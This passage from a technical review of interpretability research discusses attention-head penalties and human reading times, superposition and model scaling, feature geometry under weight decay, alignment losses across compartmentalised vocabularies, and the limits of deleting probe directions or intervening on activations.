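Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the same penalty to study a different outcome, how well language models predict human reading times. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, so a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it in context, helps predict reading times. Aoyama and Wilcox measured how much surprisal improves a regression that already includes word length and frequency. This improvement grows early in a model's training and then often shrinks, even as the model gets better at predicting text.

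In three of four reading-time datasets, the peak came at about the time specialised attention heads formed. To test whether these heads cause the subsequent decline, Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on either syntactic attention or induction heads. An induction head attends to the earlier B when A appears again after the sequence A B.

They calculated the induction penalty on repeated sequences of random tokens, separate from the ordinary training text. This makes it better targeted than the syntactic penalty. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning to use, so penalising attention to the earlier B is less likely to block attention that serves another purpose.

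Both manipulations worked. With the stronger syntactic penalty, the attachment score hardly rose during training, and stronger penalties led to lower BLiMP scores. This repeats the finding of Chen and colleagues in a different kind of model. With the induction penalty, the copying score stayed near zero, and the models gained less from earlier context.

At the end of training, the models with the syntactic penalty generally predicted reading times better than the ordinary model. The induction penalty gave mixed results and made predictions worse on one collection at both strengths. On a collection of stories, the ordinary model's fit peaked and then declined, while the fit of the models with the syntactic penalty levelled off or kept improving. In many other cases, the penalties reduced the decline without stopping it.

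Aoyama and Wilcox do not report repeating the training with different random seeds, so this evidence is weaker than results on four collections and at two penalty strengths might suggest. The same trained models produced the results on every collection, so chance variation in one model could affect the results on all four. The penalty may also work simply by making the model worse at predicting text, since an ordinary model fits human reading better at an earlier, less accurate stage of training. Comparing penalised and ordinary models at equal loss on text would test this.

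They also switched off heads one at a time in fully trained models and looked for a correlation between how specialised a head was and how much removing it improved the fit to reading times. They report that none of 200 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. That is hard to reconcile with their own example, a correlation of 0.7 across the 48 heads of one model. By the usual formula, its p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which would easily remain significant after correction. A better reason to doubt that particular heads cause the decline is that removing induction heads tended to improve the fit in the Pythia models and worsen it in GPT-2, with roughly the reverse pattern for syntactic heads.

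Penalising syntactic attention can have an effect even if deleting single heads doesn't. Several heads may do the same job, or forming these heads may change what the model learns afterwards, which deleting one later cannot undo. Aoyama and Wilcox favour the second explanation.

### Superposition and the size of a model

Because a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' vectors have to overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so that the inner product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, reading off the three features gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct values exactly. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength.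 The arrangement works well as long as features are seldom active together.

Liu and colleagues studied why larger language models have lower loss by using weight decay to control the degree of superposition in a toy model. The model compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and reconstructs them. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, independently of the others.

With weak superposition, the model represents about $m$ of the most common features and ignores the rest, so every ignored feature contributes to the loss whenever it is active:

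$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i > m} p_i.$$

The factor 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. How fast the loss falls with $m$ depends on how common the rarer features are. If $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-1.2}$ and $n$ is very large, the loss is proportional to $m^{-0.2}$, so doubling the number of dimensions lowers the loss by only 13%.

With strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the loss comes from overlap between their vectors. For $n$ vectors of length 1, the largest squared overlap is at least

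$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)},$$

which is about $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. With 1,000 features it is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. Doubling the number of dimensions should therefore roughly halve the loss, and in the trained toy models it did so for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies were very skewed, the loss fell even faster.

In the toy model, this is good evidence that superposition affects how loss depends on size, because Liu and colleagues changed superposition while keeping the data the same. The evidence for real language models is only observational, because nobody varied the degree of superposition in them. In four families of models, the size-dependent part of the loss was proportional to about $m^{-0.91}$, close to the prediction for strong superposition, but other theories can also predict a loss that falls as $1/m$. Liu and colleagues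 cite one based on averaging out noise, though they think it applies mainly to models with more capacity than the task needs.

### What else weight decay changes

The features of real text are not independent, which makes weight decay a less precise tool. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that overlap between feature vectors can help a network if the features tend to occur together. They trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. Because "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, the presence of one can help reconstruct the other.

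Such arrangements also need smaller weights, so weight decay favours them. Suppose five features always have the same value $f$. Representing each in its own dimension takes five vectors of length 1, with a total squared length of 5. All five can instead share one dimension with weights of $1/\sqrt{5}$, which reduces the total squared length to 1. The hidden activation is then $5 \times f/\sqrt{5} = \sqrt{5}f$, and multiplying it by $1/\sqrt{5}$ recovers $f$ exactly for every feature.

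Prieto and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained on text. With 200 hidden dimensions, the vectors for related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay. They were observed in two-dimensional maps of the vectors, which can distort distances. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the network's reconstruction of it, which is more direct evidence that overlap can help.

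Changing weight decay can therefore alter how features are arranged as well as how many the network represents. It can also make the measure that Liu and colleagues use inaccurate. They count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 0.5. In the five-feature example, each vector has a length of about 0.45, so the count would be zero although the network reconstructs all five features perfectly. This problem doesn't arise in their experiments, where the features are independent. But if the count fell when a researcher increased weight decay in a language model, the researcher couldn't conclude that the model represented fewer features.

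### Aligning separated parts of a language model

A loss term can also act directly on the relation between two representations. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used such a term with language models that had several copies of one vocabulary. Each copy, or compartment, has its own token for every word or piece of a word, so at the start of training, the tokens for "apple" in two compartments are no more alike than any other two tokens. The text in every compartment is ordinary English, so an ideal model would learn English once and use it in all of them.

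The models didn't learn to share representations between compartments. In a small model, the loss rose from 3.932 with one compartment to 4.086 with two and 4.242 with four. A shared solution exists, because models that started with identical vectors for corresponding tokens did as well as the model with one compartment. The separation therefore comes from the usual random initialisation and the optimiser, and it persists even though the objective favours sharing.

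Howe and Wingate then added an alignment loss to models with the usual random start. This loss is lower when the middle-layer activations for the same text in two compartments are more similar to each other than to the activations for 31 other texts. Adding it removed 84% of the extra loss with eight compartments, 83% with six, and 26% with four. It had no benefit with two.

The null result for two compartments was specific to comparisons with few texts. Varying the alignment term's coefficient could not reveal this: with five values between 0.1 and 10, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of its value without the term. But the term's strength also depends on the number of texts in each comparison. Raising that number from 32 to 128 removed 18% of the extra loss, and raising it to 512 removed 43%.

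Howe and Wingate used cosine similarity between the compartments' activations as a manipulation check. It rose most with six and eight compartments, where the alignment loss also helped most. In another experiment, they added translation data, which shows the same text in two compartments, one after the other. With six compartments and a large share of translation data, strong weight decay sharply lowered the loss without clearly changing similarity, so similarity was a poor guide to the loss. Without translation data, weight decay had almost no effect, so testing weight decay alone would have missed this effect.

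These experiments used one run per condition, and Howe and Wingate tested the alignment loss on only one model size. The large effects are less likely to be due to chance because the trends were consistent across settings, but small differences could easily be noise.

### Deleting a direction from a trained model

Most interpretability research intervenes on networks after training. A common method is to fit a linear probe for some piece of information, then delete the direction the probe uses from the network's activations. If $w$ is a unit vector in that direction, the activation $h$ becomes $h - (h \cdot w)w$. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the network needs the information, and no drop to mean that it doesn't.

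Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose a network stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second number. Accuracy collapses if later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second. In both cases $y$ is still available, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can work without it.

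Jiang tested this on small networks that keep track of something as they read a sequence, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every combination of task and architecture that Jiang tested. In one network, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% with the new probe.

A more thorough method fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. On two of Jiang's three tasks, deleting a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting many directions this way eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 4%. The networks therefore seemed to rely heavily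 on information that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

This is a better test, but it can remove too much or too little. In most cases, the procedure reached its limit of 100 of 128 directions while a probe could still do better than guessing. In one type of network, new probes still averaged 86% accuracy on a yes-or-no question. Deleting 100 directions may also remove other information the network depends on. Comparing against random deletions controls for the number of directions deleted but not for their content. On Jiang's remaining task, which involves counting brackets, deleting 100 random directions alone removed 31% to 64% of the networks' advantage.

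The clearest result came from one run on the odd-or-even task. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, but the network solved the task as well as before. That network evidently didn't need a linearly readable answer at that layer. It might still have used the information in a nonlinear form, which linear probes can't detect.

### Activations outside the normal range

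An intervention can also put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared natural activations with those created by three common intervention methods and found that each shifted the distribution.

Some shifts are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 1 may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Other shifts activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose the natural activations are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and a later unit responds only when the two numbers add up to more than 3. Copying the first number of $(2, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$ gives $(2, 2)$, which activates that unit. The output may then change in the way the researcher predicted,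 but through a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Retraining avoids this problem because all the layers of the new network learn together, so each layer receives the activations it learned to handle. It also avoids wrongly treating a structure as necessary. Chen and colleagues point out that a structure may form early and become so entangled with the rest of a network that deleting it does damage, even though a network could have learned the task without it.

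But retraining can also leave information behind, and can make the problem worse. Deleting a direction leaves existing copies of the information in place, whereas training with a penalty on that direction gives the network many thousands of steps to build new copies elsewhere. In the example with $h = (y, y)$, penalising information about $y$ in the first number would favour networks that store it in the second. Jiang's remedy works here too. After training with the penalty, the researcher can fit new probes at every layer, which takes very little computing time compared with the training.

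Both methods can also remove more than they target. A penalty on attention between grammatically linked words blocks other information that attention would have carried, and deleting 100 directions removes more than the answer to one question. Jiang controls for this with random directions. The equivalent control in retraining is a placebo penalty, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Aoyama and Wilcox used.
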